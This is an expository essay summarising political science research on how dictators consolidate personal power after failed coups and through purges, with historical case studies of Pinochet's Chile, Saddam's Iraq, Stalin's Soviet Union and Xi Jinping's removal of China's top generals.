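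Most of the change is in the security forces, where leaders promote more officers for loyalty and carry out more purges. Leaders also take more control of appointments to high office, but their control of the party's executive committee hardly changes. Since a purge is an obvious response to a coup, the researchers also recalculated the security score without purges and found a smaller but still clear rise.

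A leader who survives a coup might have been about to gain power anyway. To test this, the researchers compared 23 leaders who had survived a coup with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other leaders chosen to match the survivors before the failed coup. The mix was drawn from 39 leaders who had experienced a successful coup but no failed one. They reasoned that the two groups faced similar dangers, because luck has a lot to do with whether a coup succeeds. The scores of the survivors and the mix moved together before the failed coups, and a year afterward the survivors were 0.06 ahead. However, leaders who eventually lose to a coup may have been worse at gaining control all along, which would make the effect of surviving look too large.

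A leader's power grab can also come first and provoke the coup. In Algeria in 1967, Houari Boumédiène stopped convening the ruling council, where his rivals had a majority, and on 10 December dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Within days Colonel Tahar Zbiri, who led the rival faction, launched a coup that failed. Boumédiène's score rose from 0.427 to 0.59, but he had begun to sideline his partners before the coup attempt. Algeria may be unusual, since the researchers found no clear rise in scores in the one to three years before failed coups.

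The researchers also tested whether a coup is just an excuse for a crackdown, in which case other kinds of violence should work as well. They ran the same analysis on failed assassination attempts and on the outbreak of civil wars. Scores fell sharply after the assassination attempts before slowly recovering, and dipped slightly after civil wars began. This fits their argument that challenges from inside the regime are what matter, since assassins are often outsiders and rebels nearly always are.

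The effect is weaker in the long run. Across leaders' whole careers, with time in office and economic conditions taken into account, yearly scores were only about 0.05 higher after a failed coup, and most of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Perhaps dictators who don't face a failed coup catch up, and a failed coup mainly speeds up a concentration of power that many would have reached later.

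Personal rule can develop quickly. In Sierra Leone, officers attacked the residence of Siaka Stevens on 23 March 1971 and nearly succeeded. Within three days he had a defence pact with neighbouring Guinea, whose troops soon arrived to guard him. On 4 April he proposed a new paramilitary force. By the end of the month parliament had passed a new constitution and then amended it to give him an executive presidency, with more power over political and military appointments. His score rose from 0.25 to 0.585.

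The researchers contrast Iraq with Russia to show how much the pace can vary. In June 1973 the head of Iraq's public security department tried to overthrow President Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr and his deputy, Saddam Hussein. Iraq's score rose from 0.521 before the attempt to 0.782 the year after. Russia under Vladimir Putin, who faced no coup attempt in the 2000s, started at almost the same level, and its score rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the decade. Iraq's score rose four times as much in about a year as Russia's did in ten. The researchers chose these two cases, which differ in much besides the coup attempt. Al-Bakr was also still president in 1974, but it was Saddam who had tightened his grip on the regime, which Iraq's score does not show.

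## When do leaders purge the people who helped them to power?

Dismissing a powerful general makes a later coup harder but gives him a reason to attempt one immediately, while his officers still obey him. In Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army ignored the replacement Sharif had chosen, and within 17 hours it had arrested both him and Sharif.

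The political scientist Jun Sudduth thinks leaders wait to purge until a coup would probably fail. Many other scholars have argued that leaders purge when they most fear a coup.

### Purging while the officers are weak

In Svolik's model, leaders get away with taking power because their allies cannot see clearly what they are doing. But purges are usually public, so Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, starts from officers who can see everything the leader does. They compare their chance of overthrowing him now, p₁, with the chance they expect to have later, p₂. A purge takes time to work, since dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. If the leader purges with severity c, the officers' later chance falls to

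p₂ / (1 + c)

They put up with the purge as long as this is at least p₁, so the most severe purge he can get away with is c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of success now, and the officers expect that to rise to 50% next year. If the leader purges just enough to hold next year's chance at 20%, the officers gain nothing by rebelling first. If he tries to cut it to 10%, they have a better chance if they rebel now. If the officers are already as strong as they will ever be, even a mild purge would leave them weaker than they are today, which gives them a reason to rebel before it happens. So the leader does best to purge when the danger is low but likely to rise.

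The model allows only one purge, so it understates the risk to officers who wait. In Sudduth's data, leaders who had purged before were more likely to purge again, so officers who wait to recover their strength may never recover it.

According to Sudduth, officers are in a weak position to challenge a new leader just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that enough armed men support him, so anyone considering a move against him expects few partners. This evidence becomes less reliable as loyalties shift. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within a few months dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, organized a coup, but other officers refused to join it and the regime executed its leaders.

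To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports to date purges of military and security chiefs under 438 leaders in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. There was a purge in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten. The index of personalism doesn't show when each purge happened because, as Sudduth (2021) explains in *Purging Militaries*, once a leader has jailed or killed officers, it normally counts him as doing so every year until he falls.

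Sudduth found that leaders who came to power in a coup purged more than other leaders for roughly their first five years, and were less likely to be overthrown in a coup for roughly their first two. The difference in purges remained when Sudduth left out the removal of people tied to the previous government, so those removals don't fully explain it. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged least at the start, when they faced a high risk of a coup.

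The low risk of a coup could partly result from the purges, though. A new leader who removes his rivals in his first few months will probably face fewer coups in the following year, even if those rivals were dangerous at the time. Sudduth also estimated each leader's risk of overthrow year by year, and found that leaders purged more when the risk was below the usual level for their country. But those estimates depend partly on how the leader took power and how long he had been in office, so they are not an independent check.

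In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) note that the result appears to conflict with a 1990 study by Londregan and Poole, which found that a successful coup makes another more likely for up to six years. Both could be right. A country that has just had a coup may be more prone to coups than most, while the coup's leader may be briefly safer than a dictator who took office peacefully.

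Surviving a failed coup may give a leader a similar opening, as the rise in personalism after such coups suggests. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Sudduth's doctoral dissertation (published as Koga 2013), covers 438 dictators in 110 countries. It finds that a failed coup raises the yearly chance of a military purge by seven percentage points at first and by five points six years later, and that the effect fades after about eight years. Punishing the plotters accounts for 80% of purges in the first year after the coup, 36% in the second and none in the next four.

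The dissertation has weaker evidence that these leaders were safe from further coups. Those who had survived one attempt were more likely to face another failed attempt. Successful coups appeared to become less likely, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Some of these leaders may have kept purging because officers were still plotting against them.

### Who goes and who stays

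Goldring and Matthews traced 289 individual members of 32 ruling bodies, such as juntas and party committees, that took power in coups between 1948 and 2000. They counted a member as purged only if the leader expelled him from the body and he lost all his other powerful posts.

| Member of the ruling body | Number | Share purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security figure who helped lead the coup | 82 | 17.1% |
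| Other military or security figure | 114 | 3.5% |
| Civilian who helped lead the coup | 9 | 11.1% |
| Other civilian | 84 | 14.3% |

Goldring and Matthews argue that a leader who took power in a coup prefers to purge civilians, because he needs officers to deal with protests and foreign enemies. The exception, they argue, is officers who helped him seize power, whom he is willing to purge because they have shown that they will overthrow a ruler. The data include only 18 purges of military and security figures in all, and the nine civilian plotters are too few to support any conclusion. Keeping a civilian plotter can be a mistake. After the Afghan communists' coup of 1978, Nur Muhammad Taraki's regime sent one civilian plotter, Babrak Karmal, to Prague as an ambassador. Another, Hafizullah Amin, stayed and later had Taraki killed.

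*To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) compares the founding members of 16 ruling bodies with people who joined later. Among the 572 members who served between 1922 and 2020, leaders purged 32% of the founders and 11% of the later members. Founders bargain for their posts while the leader still needs their support, fill their ministries with their own followers, and often know one another from the original conspiracy.

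The study found little sign that leaders purge founders mainly in the early years, which seems to contradict Sudduth. But Sudduth expects an early peak only for leaders who took power in a coup, and the study's sample includes long-lived communist parties such as those of China and the Soviet Union.

Loyal service seems to protect people in some circumstances. *The Morning After*, a post on the Journal of Politics blog by Laure Bokobza and four colleagues, summarizes their research on more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships from 1966 to 2016. In the year after a failed coup, leaders replaced an extra 8 to 11% of the cabinet. Ministers of defence and foreign affairs, deputy prime ministers and others of high rank were at greater risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the leader's party. Loyal veterans with minor portfolios were in no more danger than usual.

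A history with the leader therefore endangers founders but protects veteran ministers, perhaps because a minister who has served for years and stayed out of a coup has given some evidence of loyalty, while a fellow plotter has shown that he can help bring down a government. The studies also cover different people. Many cabinets are full of technical experts, whereas Goldring and Matthews studied the body that actually ruled, and length of service made no difference in their 2021 data.

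Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of The Morning After*, reran the cabinet study with other statistical methods, and the study's main results held up in nearly every test. They also replaced failed coups with an estimate of each country's yearly risk of a coup attempt. When they compared years in the same country, higher risk went with more cabinet turnover, the opposite of what Sudduth found for officers. The link disappeared when they compared years under the same leader.

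The conflict may come from how they estimated risk. Their estimate relies heavily on recent coup attempts, so many of the "high-risk" years follow a failed coup, when Sudduth would expect purges too. It also covers failed attempts, which Sudduth's measure excludes. And dismissing a trade minister is less risky for a leader than dismissing a general.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a purge. Some require jail or death, while others include dismissals and demotions, according to *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, on the politics blog The Loop. Baturo and Olar warn that studies may lump purges together with ordinary reshuffles. The definition matters because many purges are bloodless. Sudduth's later dataset covers 1,007 military purges between 1965 and 2005, and most leaders in it never carried out a violent one.

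### The steps of a purge

The leader first has to identify his rivals. He can rarely be sure who is disloyal, so he may look for people who could harm him because they have troops, a following or experience of plotting. He may also purge someone who poses no threat. Goldring finds in *Purges* that leaders sometimes use colleagues as scapegoats to calm an angry public.

He then has to cut the rival off from his supporters. In *Double-Edged Swords* (2026), Sudduth describes how this works in an army. A dismissed general can no longer sound out his peers at meetings or offer his subordinates promotions. Once the regime has labelled him an enemy, people who stay in touch with him risk sharing his fate. Sharif failed at this step. He acted while Musharraf was abroad, but Musharraf's generals still commanded their troops.

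Isolation also helps explain what leaders do with the people they purge. Goldring and Matthews found that leaders jailed half of the 46 founders they purged and executed only two. Of the 45 purged members who had joined later, leaders executed 20 and jailed eight. A founder whom the leader releases or exiles can go on plotting. Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled Nito Alves from the party's top committee but left him free while an investigation continued. Alves launched a coup in 1977, and his men killed seven hostages from the leadership before the coup failed.

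Killing powerful colleagues can frighten the others into turning on the leader. Francisco Macías Nguema, the dictator of Equatorial Guinea, reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared he would be next. He overthrew Macías in 1979 and had him executed.

A leader can also make a rival's colleagues take part in the purge. When Yugoslavia's Communists broke with the Soviet Union in 1948, Sreten Žujović spoke against their leader, Tito, at a meeting of the party's central committee. The other members overwhelmingly denounced Žujović and accused him of spying for the Soviets, and he went to prison. People who have denounced a colleague in public cannot easily defend him later, and each has watched the others take the leader's side. Kim Jong Un of North Korea likewise chose to dismiss his powerful uncle, Jang Song Thaek,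 at a party meeting.

Finally, the leader fills the vacancy or keeps the post for himself. A newcomer has less to bargain with than the founder he replaces, so the leader can give him fewer powers. The newcomer also inherits a staff he didn't choose and owes his job to the leader. This makes him easier to remove, at least until he builds a following of his own.

### Does purging keep leaders in power?

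Goldring and Matthews cite a 2018 study by Easton and Siverson as initial evidence that purges lengthen a dictator's rule. That study covers only what leaders did after failed coups, so it cannot show how purges affect a leader's survival at other times. Sudduth reports more broadly that a military purge in the past three years makes a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13% less likely.

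Sudduth's own theory is a reason to be cautious about both findings. If leaders purge when their officers are too weak to resist, those who purge should be safer than other leaders even if purging does nothing to protect them. The comparison can also miss purges that provoke an immediate coup, depending on how researchers date them. The evidence is therefore better on when leaders purge than on how much they gain by it.

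### China's generals

Most purges in these studies remove one or a few people. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has removed nearly all of his high command. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, and in late 2022 six generals sat on it with him. By March 2026 he had removed five of them. The first was Li Shangfu, the defence minister, in 2023, followed by Miao Hua, who ran the military's political work, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, fell with him. Only Zhang Shengmin, who was in charge of military discipline, remained. Xi had also removed dozens of other senior officers in less than three years.

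The removals look like a sign of strength because nobody retaliated. Sudduth argues that when a leader purges top generals and nothing happens to him, other officers conclude that resistance is hopeless, which makes the next purge safer. Purging generals may also protect him from civilian rivals. A challenge to a Chinese leader would probably go through the party rather than start with a coup, but its organizers would still want senior officers on their side. Sudduth cites research showing that officials with extensive military ties are less likely to rise to the party's top bodies.

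Xi had promoted many of the officers he later purged, and Zhang Youxia had seemed a close ally. Xi may have chosen badly, or he may have feared they could become threats in office. Zhang was one of the few Chinese commanders with substantial combat experience, and other officers respected him. Sudduth suggests that years in a powerful post would have let Zhang build a following, whatever his intentions.

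A leader can be strong and still distrust his officers, and in Sudduth's model a purge requires something like both. He can purge safely only while his officers are weak, and he gains from it only if he expects them to become more dangerous.

Corruption is a third possibility. When he took power, Xi promised to stamp it out of the armed forces, and the official announcement about Zhang cited violations of law and political discipline. In *Purging Militaries*, Sudduth cites Xi as a leader who can present a purge as punishment for crime even when he clearly means to increase his power. The charges may still be true. But if corruption is widespread among senior officers, Xi can find a real offence by almost any general he wants to remove, so the charges reveal little about why he chose these five.

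## How did collective rule become one-man rule in Chile, Iraq and the Soviet Union?

A purge is usually one step in a longer process. Chile's junta of 1973, Iraq's Ba'ath Party and the Soviet Communist leadership all began with several people sharing power, until one man rose above the rest. To get there, Augusto Pinochet first relied on a secret police force and the title of president, Saddam Hussein on his party's security organization, and Joseph Stalin on the office that handed out party jobs. Saddam's and Stalin's colleagues eventually lost all power to stop them, while Pinochet's kept some, though historians disagree about how much.

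### Chile, 1973 to 1980

On 11 September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. A junta of four commanders took his place: Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. Pinochet chaired the junta because the army was the oldest service. According to Valenzuela's *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile* (1997), the commanders originally planned to take one-year turns as chair.

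Chile's four junta members governed together at first. Cristi published the secret minutes of their first meetings, held two days after the coup, in *La génesis de la Constitución de 1980* (1998). The four agreed to close Congress and outlaw the Marxist parties. Any of them could act alone in an emergency if he informed the others afterwards. For important posts, ministers had to submit three names for the junta to choose from. That November a decree required every member's signature on new laws, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* (1985).

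Pinochet first used the secret police to concentrate power in his own hands. In mid-November 1973 he secretly created the National Intelligence Directorate, or DINA, outside the normal chain of command. Its director, Colonel Manuel Contreras, took orders only from him. The National Security Archive's *The Pinochet Regime Declassified* (2024), a collection of mostly American documents, shows that other officers soon became alarmed. Eleven weeks after DINA's creation, a senior Chilean officer told an American attaché that the country had three sources of power: "Pinochet, God and DINA". Others called it "the monster". Yet in June 1974 the junta signed a decree that legalized DINA and, in three secret articles, let it detain and interrogate people. For the next three years DINA carried out most of the regime's secret arrests, torture and disappearances.

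The same month, the junta dropped the plan to rotate the chair. A new statute, adopted on Pinochet's initiative, gave him sole executive power and the title of Supreme Chief of the Nation. On 17 December 1974, fifteen months after the coup, another decree made him President of the Republic. Valenzuela thinks this second title mattered a good deal because Chile had a long tradition of strong presidents whom the armed forces obeyed, and every law that mentioned the president now gave its powers to Pinochet alone.

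The other commanders still had a say in making laws, because the statute required the junta to decide unanimously. But Pinochet remained a member, so he could veto any law meant to restrain him. Observers had trouble deciding what to call the result. The State Department's September 1975 intelligence memorandum, *Chile After Two Years of Military Rule*, uses both "the junta" and "the Pinochet government" for the rulers within a few lines.

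Leigh resisted most openly. At the end of 1977 Pinochet called a referendum that asked Chileans to support him against foreign criticism of the regime's human rights record. Leigh objected, and so did the comptroller general, whose office checked whether government decrees were legal. Pinochet forced both out in 1978. Leigh lost his post on 24 July, six days after an Italian newspaper published an interview with him, which Makinde (2019) describes in a blog post. In it, Leigh said that Chileans' freedom could not be denied indefinitely. He also said he would reconsider his place on the junta if the state proved to have taken part in the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador whom DINA agents had killed with a car bomb in Washington in 1976.

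Under the junta's rules, a member could leave only through death, resignation or lasting incapacity. Leigh was healthy and would not resign, so Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza declared him incapable of serving. The rule failed because Merino and Mendoza, whom it also protected, helped Pinochet get around it.

Leigh's removal could have started the chain of expulsions that Acemoglu and his co-authors considered. It went no further, partly because the air force kept its planes and its vote on the junta. Fernando Matthei took over Leigh's command and his seat. Most of the air force's other generals left too, and Matthei owed his promotion to the men who had dismissed Leigh, but Pinochet still needed his signature.

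### Could the other commanders stop Pinochet?

Valenzuela describes Pinochet's regime as one-man rule. He argues that Pinochet made policy with his own advisers and ministers, many of whom had no political standing before he chose them, and that the other commanders could do little to change his decisions. Officers never tried to impose a policy or an appointment on him. Scholars who share this view also point to his control of army promotions and retirements, which he used to end the careers of possible rivals.

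Robert Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that the Chilean dictatorship "was not personalist". He began his research believing that it was, but changed his mind after reading more than 300 bound volumes of papers behind the junta's laws, along with transcripts of its meetings from 1973 to 1990. A retired officer lent him the transcripts, which show commanders proposing amendments, objecting to bills and delaying them. Barros concludes that neither Pinochet nor anyone else could dominate the legal system, because laws needed unanimous consent.

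The two accounts differ most over the constitution of 1980. Pinochet put it to a referendum that September and won with 67% of the vote. There was no electoral roll, and officials counted blank ballots as votes in favour. The constitution named him president for another eight years. Valenzuela sees it as the culmination of Pinochet's effort to gain power at the other commanders' expense, and thinks he expected to serve a further term after that. According to Barros, Pinochet had tried to take both executive and legislative power, but the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The constitution therefore left the junta in place as the legislature, which made it look as though Pinochet had simply extended his rule.

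These readings are more compatible than they sound. The constitution confirmed the power Pinochet had gained since 1974, and the other commanders kept him from gaining much more. The constitution also created a constitutional court with power over the regime's own laws, and the junta could no longer amend the constitution by itself. In 1985 the court ruled that an electoral tribunal had to oversee the next vote on the presidency. Pinochet's opponents therefore got voter registration and a supervised count, which they had lacked in 1980.

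That vote was due by early 1989. The commanders would nominate one candidate, and Chileans would vote yes or no. In June 1987, Merino said that Pinochet, at 71, was too old to stand, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chilean Air Force Chief Backs Civilian to Succeed Pinochet*. The next day Matthei agreed that the candidate should be a civilian. But in August 1988 the commanders unanimously nominated Pinochet.

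The rules gave them little reason to hold out. If they failed to agree, a National Security Council would choose the candidate by simple majority. For this decision it had eight members: Pinochet, the four members of the junta, the president of the Supreme Court, the chairman of the Council of State and the comptroller general. Pinochet had by then left the junta, where one of his generals, Humberto Gordon, represented the army. Even if the navy, air force and police had all voted against Pinochet, the other five could have nominated him.

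Pinochet lost the vote on 5 October 1988 by 54.7% to 43%. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* describes that night. Early in the evening the government cut the junta off from the army's results, so its members relied on figures from the opposition's campaign. To limit Pinochet's options, Matthei told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that the opposition seemed to have won. At about one in the morning a furious Pinochet asked the junta to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and talked of using them to have the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused twice, and then Gordon and the police commander, Rodolfo Stange, also refused.

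The agency had not fully evaluated the report, and part of it comes from Matthei, whom it portrays favorably. Other evidence suggests that Pinochet did not have enough support. American officials had warned the Chilean military not to cancel the vote, and the police had refused an order to lift their cordon against street demonstrations, according to an informant's account reported by the National Security Archive (2018). Gordon's refusal is especially significant because he was an army general who owed his seat to Pinochet.

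Barros makes the stronger case about lawmaking and about how Pinochet's presidency ended, but his evidence is weaker on the secret police and the army. DINA could kidnap people without a new law. In 1977, after American investigators began examining DINA's part in Letelier's murder, the regime replaced it with a new agency that also answered only to Pinochet. Minutes of the commanders' meetings can show what they argued about, but not which matters they decided were not worth raising.

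Geddes and colleagues argue that officers can restrain a military dictator because each has his own men and weapons. In Chile, each commander led an entire branch of the armed forces. Pinochet could choose the army's generals, but he couldn't make the navy part of the army. This helps explain why researchers can reasonably score him as a personalist leader even though other men still had to sign his laws.

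### Iraq, 1968 to 1979

Iraq's Ba'ath Party seized power twice in July 1968. It was a small, secretive Arab nationalist party that had governed for nine months in 1963 before army officers threw it out. It needed officers' help to return. On 17 July it overthrew President Abd al-Rahman Arif with two officers from outside the party, Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayif of military intelligence and Republican Guard commander Ibrahim al-Da'ud. Nayif became prime minister and Da'ud defence minister. On 30 July, while Da'ud was visiting Iraqi troops in Jordan, the Ba'athists ended the partnership by arresting Nayif at the palace and putting him on a plane out of the country.

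Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, a general who led the party, became president, prime minister and chairman of the Revolutionary Command Council, which held supreme authority. All five council members, including al-Bakr, were army or air force officers. Saddam Hussein, who had helped to arrest Nayif, was a 31-year-old civilian and a relative of al-Bakr's from the Tikrit area. He became the council's vice-chairman only in November 1969, when it grew to fifteen members and admitted the party's civilian leaders.

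Saddam first built his power through the party's security organization. It had been a small underground network before the coup, and he now used it to watch officers, officials and other party members. An officer planning a coup had to approach colleagues, any of whom might now be informing for the party. The party also placed its own men in army units and decided who could enter the military college. Al-Bakr had reason to allow this, since officers had removed the Ba'ath from power in 1963 and a young civilian with no troops probably seemed less dangerous to him than another general.

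The strongest generals under al-Bakr were Hardan al-Tikriti, the defence minister, and Salih Mahdi Ammash, the interior minister. Their rivalry made it harder for them to resist together. In April 1970 both became vice-presidents and gave up their ministries, which left them with less control over armed men. Al-Bakr and Saddam dismissed al-Tikriti that October while he was abroad, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait the following March. Ammash lost his post in September 1971 and went to Moscow as ambassador.

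The next challenge came from the security services. Nadhim Kazzar, the head of public security, was a civilian party member who had risen under Saddam. On 30 June 1973 he took the defence and interior ministers hostage and sent gunmen to Baghdad airport to kill al-Bakr, who was returning from a visit to Eastern Europe. The plane was late, and the gunmen left, apparently because they thought the plot had been exposed. Kazzar fled towards Iran with his hostages. The defence minister died in the shooting that followed, and the regime soon captured Kazzar and executed him.

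Al-Bakr and Saddam both gained from Kazzar's plot. The regime amended the constitution to give the president more power, and its personalism score jumped. It also jailed Abd al-Khaliq al-Samarra'i, a leading party thinker and one of the few civilians who could have competed with Saddam, on the charge that he had known of the plot. Saddam rebuilt the security services to make it harder for a single chief to turn one of them against him, and placed relatives in important posts. Most of the evidence about Kazzar's aims comes from the regime that killed him, so it is hard to tell whether al-Samarra'i was involved.

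Over the next six years al-Bakr remained president while more and more officials reported to his deputy, Saddam. Iraq had nationalized its main oil company in 1972, and its oil revenue rose about tenfold in two years, which gave the leadership far more money for salaries, weapons and informers. In 1977 Adnan Khairallah became defence minister. He was Saddam's cousin and brother-in-law, and al-Bakr's son-in-law. By then Saddam could replace al-Bakr without overthrowing him, by waiting until the old general, who was in poor health, agreed to go or could no longer refuse.

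Al-Bakr resigned on 16 July 1979 and Saddam succeeded him. Muhyi Abd al-Husayn Mashhadi, the secretary of the Revolutionary Command Council, had reportedly objected to the handover and asked for a vote. On 22 July Saddam called several hundred party officials to a hall in Baghdad and had the meeting filmed. Mashhadi, who was already under arrest, confessed to taking part in a Syrian plot. Then the leadership read out a list of names. Guards led away more than sixty men one by one, while some of those still seated shouted their loyalty to Saddam.

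A court of council members sentenced 22 of the accused to death, including five who had sat on the council. Al-Samarra'i, who had been in prison for six years, was also among the dead. Party officials from around the country formed the firing squads and so took part in killing their colleagues, though the regime never produced convincing evidence of a Syrian plot. The film then showed other party members that high rank gave them little protection.

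The process had taken eleven years. Of the five officers on the original council, al-Bakr had retired, al-Tikriti and the defence minister of 1973 were dead, and Ammash was abroad. Only Sa'dun Ghaydan, the interior minister whom Kazzar had taken hostage, was still in the government. Saddam kept the council and the party's committees, but members who opposed him could no longer expect to keep their jobs, or perhaps their lives.

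### The Soviet Union, 1922 to 1938

When Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922, he was one of seven full members of its Politburo, the committee that decided policy. His new job looked administrative compared with the other members' roles. Vladimir Lenin was the unquestioned leader, but he had his first stroke in May 1922 and died in January 1924. Leon Trotsky ran the army. Grigory Zinoviev led the party in Petrograd, later Leningrad, and headed the Communist International, while Lev Kamenev led the party in Moscow. The other two were Alexei Rykov, who later became head of government, and Mikhail Tomsky, who ran the trade unions.

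The secretariat helped decide who became a party secretary in the provinces. Those secretaries strongly influenced who went to party congresses as delegates. The delegates elected the Central Committee, which elected the Politburo and confirmed the general secretary. A secretary who owed his post to Stalin could therefore help elect the people who kept Stalin in office. The secretariat made thousands of appointments a year, far too many for Stalin to have chosen a personal follower for each. But local secretaries often had their own reasons to support him. They were fighting local rivals and wanted Moscow's backing, and they had little sympathy for critics who demanded freer elections inside the party.

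In notes he dictated in December 1922 and January 1923, Lenin warned that Stalin had concentrated enormous power in his own hands, and urged the party to find a way to remove him as general secretary. Senior party members heard the notes in May 1924, after Lenin's death. Zinoviev and Kamenev defended Stalin because they feared Trotsky more, who was famous and had built the Red Army. With their help, Stalin forced Trotsky out of his army post in January 1925.

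Zinoviev and Kamenev then turned against Stalin. At the party congress of December 1925, Kamenev openly opposed the creation of a single leader and lost by 559 votes to 65. Nearly all his votes came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev had influenced appointments much as Stalin had elsewhere. Within weeks Stalin's allies had taken over the Leningrad party, and Sergei Kirov became its head. Trotsky joined them in opposition in 1926, too late to stop Stalin. The party expelled all three in late 1927, and the government deported Trotsky from the country in early 1929.

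Stalin's partners against them had been Rykov, Tomsky and Nikolai Bukharin, who edited the party newspaper. The three split with him in 1928 over the seizure of grain from peasants. That July Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, whom he had helped defeat, and told him Stalin would destroy them all. Stalin's allies removed the Moscow party secretary, who had sided with Bukharin, and took over the leadership of the trade unions. Bukharin lost his seat on the Politburo in November 1929, and Tomsky and Rykov lost theirs in 1930.

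Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin each helped to remove colleagues and were then removed themselves. The junta members in Acemoglu's model would have foreseen this, but these three apparently misjudged Stalin's power. They could see Trotsky's army and hear his speeches, but they could not tell how many provincial secretaries would vote with Stalin.

By the end of 1929, nearly eight years after he became general secretary, Stalin had beaten every major rival. Historians used to disagree about how much the Politburo could restrain him after that, and some believed a moderate faction resisted him in the early 1930s. In *Master of the House*, Khlevniuk (2008) uses Soviet archives that had long been closed to trace how the Politburo's collective leadership weakened. He finds little sign of lasting moderate and radical factions. Members took moderate or radical positions depending largely on the interests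 of the departments they ran.

Stalin's Politburo colleagues could still cause him trouble. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, had known Stalin since before the revolution and fiercely defended his own managers. In August 1933, while Stalin was on holiday, the Politburo rebuked a prosecutor whose remarks about unfinished combine harvesters had angered Ordzhonikidze. When Stalin complained by letter, his colleagues withdrew the rebuke they had issued without him.

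Khlevniuk dates the "Stalinization of the politburo" to 1928–1930 and devotes separate chapters to the crisis of 1931–33, the apparent relaxation of 1934, and the mixture of terror and conciliation in 1935 and 1936. On this account, several years passed between Stalin's defeat of Bukharin and his rule by terror. During those years he dominated men who ran large parts of the state and whose followers and reputations did not come from him.

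The terror of 1937–38 removed many of these people. Ordzhonikidze died in February 1937, almost certainly by suicide, a few weeks after a court sentenced his deputy to be shot. At a long meeting that began days later, the Central Committee expelled Bukharin and Rykov from the party, and the police arrested them there. Many others who took part in the meeting were soon arrested too.

The party congress of 1934 elected 139 full and candidate members to the Central Committee. According to Nikita Khrushchev's secret speech of 1956, the regime arrested and shot 98 of them (70%), mostly in 1937 and 1938, and arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 congress delegates (56%). Most of these people had risen or kept their posts while Stalin controlled appointments and were not old opponents of his, and the congress had celebrated his success. Stalin had become leader by choosing officials, but he evidently did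 not think it was safe to keep them.

The security police shot about 680,000 people in those two years. Most were ordinary citizens, and only a small share were party leaders. Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and Kliment Voroshilov, who had signed lists of people to be shot, were among the leaders who survived. The Politburo's formal meetings became rare, and Stalin settled business with whichever colleagues he chose to invite.

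### How long it took, and whose help they still needed

If the Soviet count starts at the Communists' seizure of power in 1917, as the counts for Chile and Iraq start at their seizures, Stalin took twelve years to defeat his rivals instead of seven and a half. The end points are also a matter of judgement. Pinochet became president after fifteen months and removed Leigh after less than five years, but he never reached the position Saddam held in August 1979.

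| | Chile | Iraq | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Coup, September 1973 | Coups, July 1968 | Stalin becomes general secretary, April 1922 |
| First lever | Secret police | Party security | Party appointments |
| Last major rival removed | Leigh, July 1978 | Mashhadi and others, August 1979 | Bukharin, November 1929 |
| Time taken | Under 5 years | 11 years | 7½ years, with the terror ending 9 years later |
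| Limits that remained | Other commanders' votes and forces, the court, the 1988 vote | No colleague able to refuse him safely | No colleague able to refuse him safely after 1938 |
| Work the leader still needed from others | Signing laws, commanding the navy and air force, policing the capital | Informing on officers, commanding troops, carrying out executions | Running industry and the provinces, arresting and shooting |

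These three countries were chosen because one man came out on top in each, so they can't show how often that happens or which lever works fastest. A fair comparison would also need leaders who tried the same things and failed, and juntas such as Argentina's in which no leader gained as much power. Even in these three countries, holding one lever was not always enough. Kazzar ran a secret police force and died trying to use it, and Zinoviev had the support of the Leningrad party but lost it within weeks. The countries also differed in their wealth, their armies and the foreign threats they faced, so we can't know whether Stalin would have needed eleven years in Iraq or whether Saddam could have overcome resistance from Chile's navy.

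All three leaders could replace individual subordinates much more easily than they could do without their work. Pinochet could swap one air force commander for another, but in October 1988 he had nobody who would order troops into Santiago for him. Saddam dismissed or killed the generals of the 1968 coup and then had to trust other officers with the army. In 1938 Stalin decided to get rid of Nikolai Yezhov, the police chief who had carried out the terror for him. He first brought Lavrentii Beria from Georgia to be Yezhov's deputy. Stalin had Yezhov arrested and shot only after Beria had taken over the police and brought in his own men.

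## Can a ruling party keep its leader in check?

Stalin had filled the Soviet Communist Party with people he chose, but the party later removed his successor, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to oust Khrushchev as first secretary. He replied that only the Central Committee could do that. Military aircraft flew its members to Moscow, and they backed Khrushchev, who had promoted many of them. By October 1964 he had lost their support. Leonid Brezhnev and others in the Presidium, with the head of the KGB on their side, called him back from holiday, and the Central Committee approved his removal. It also resolved that nobody should again lead both the party and the government.

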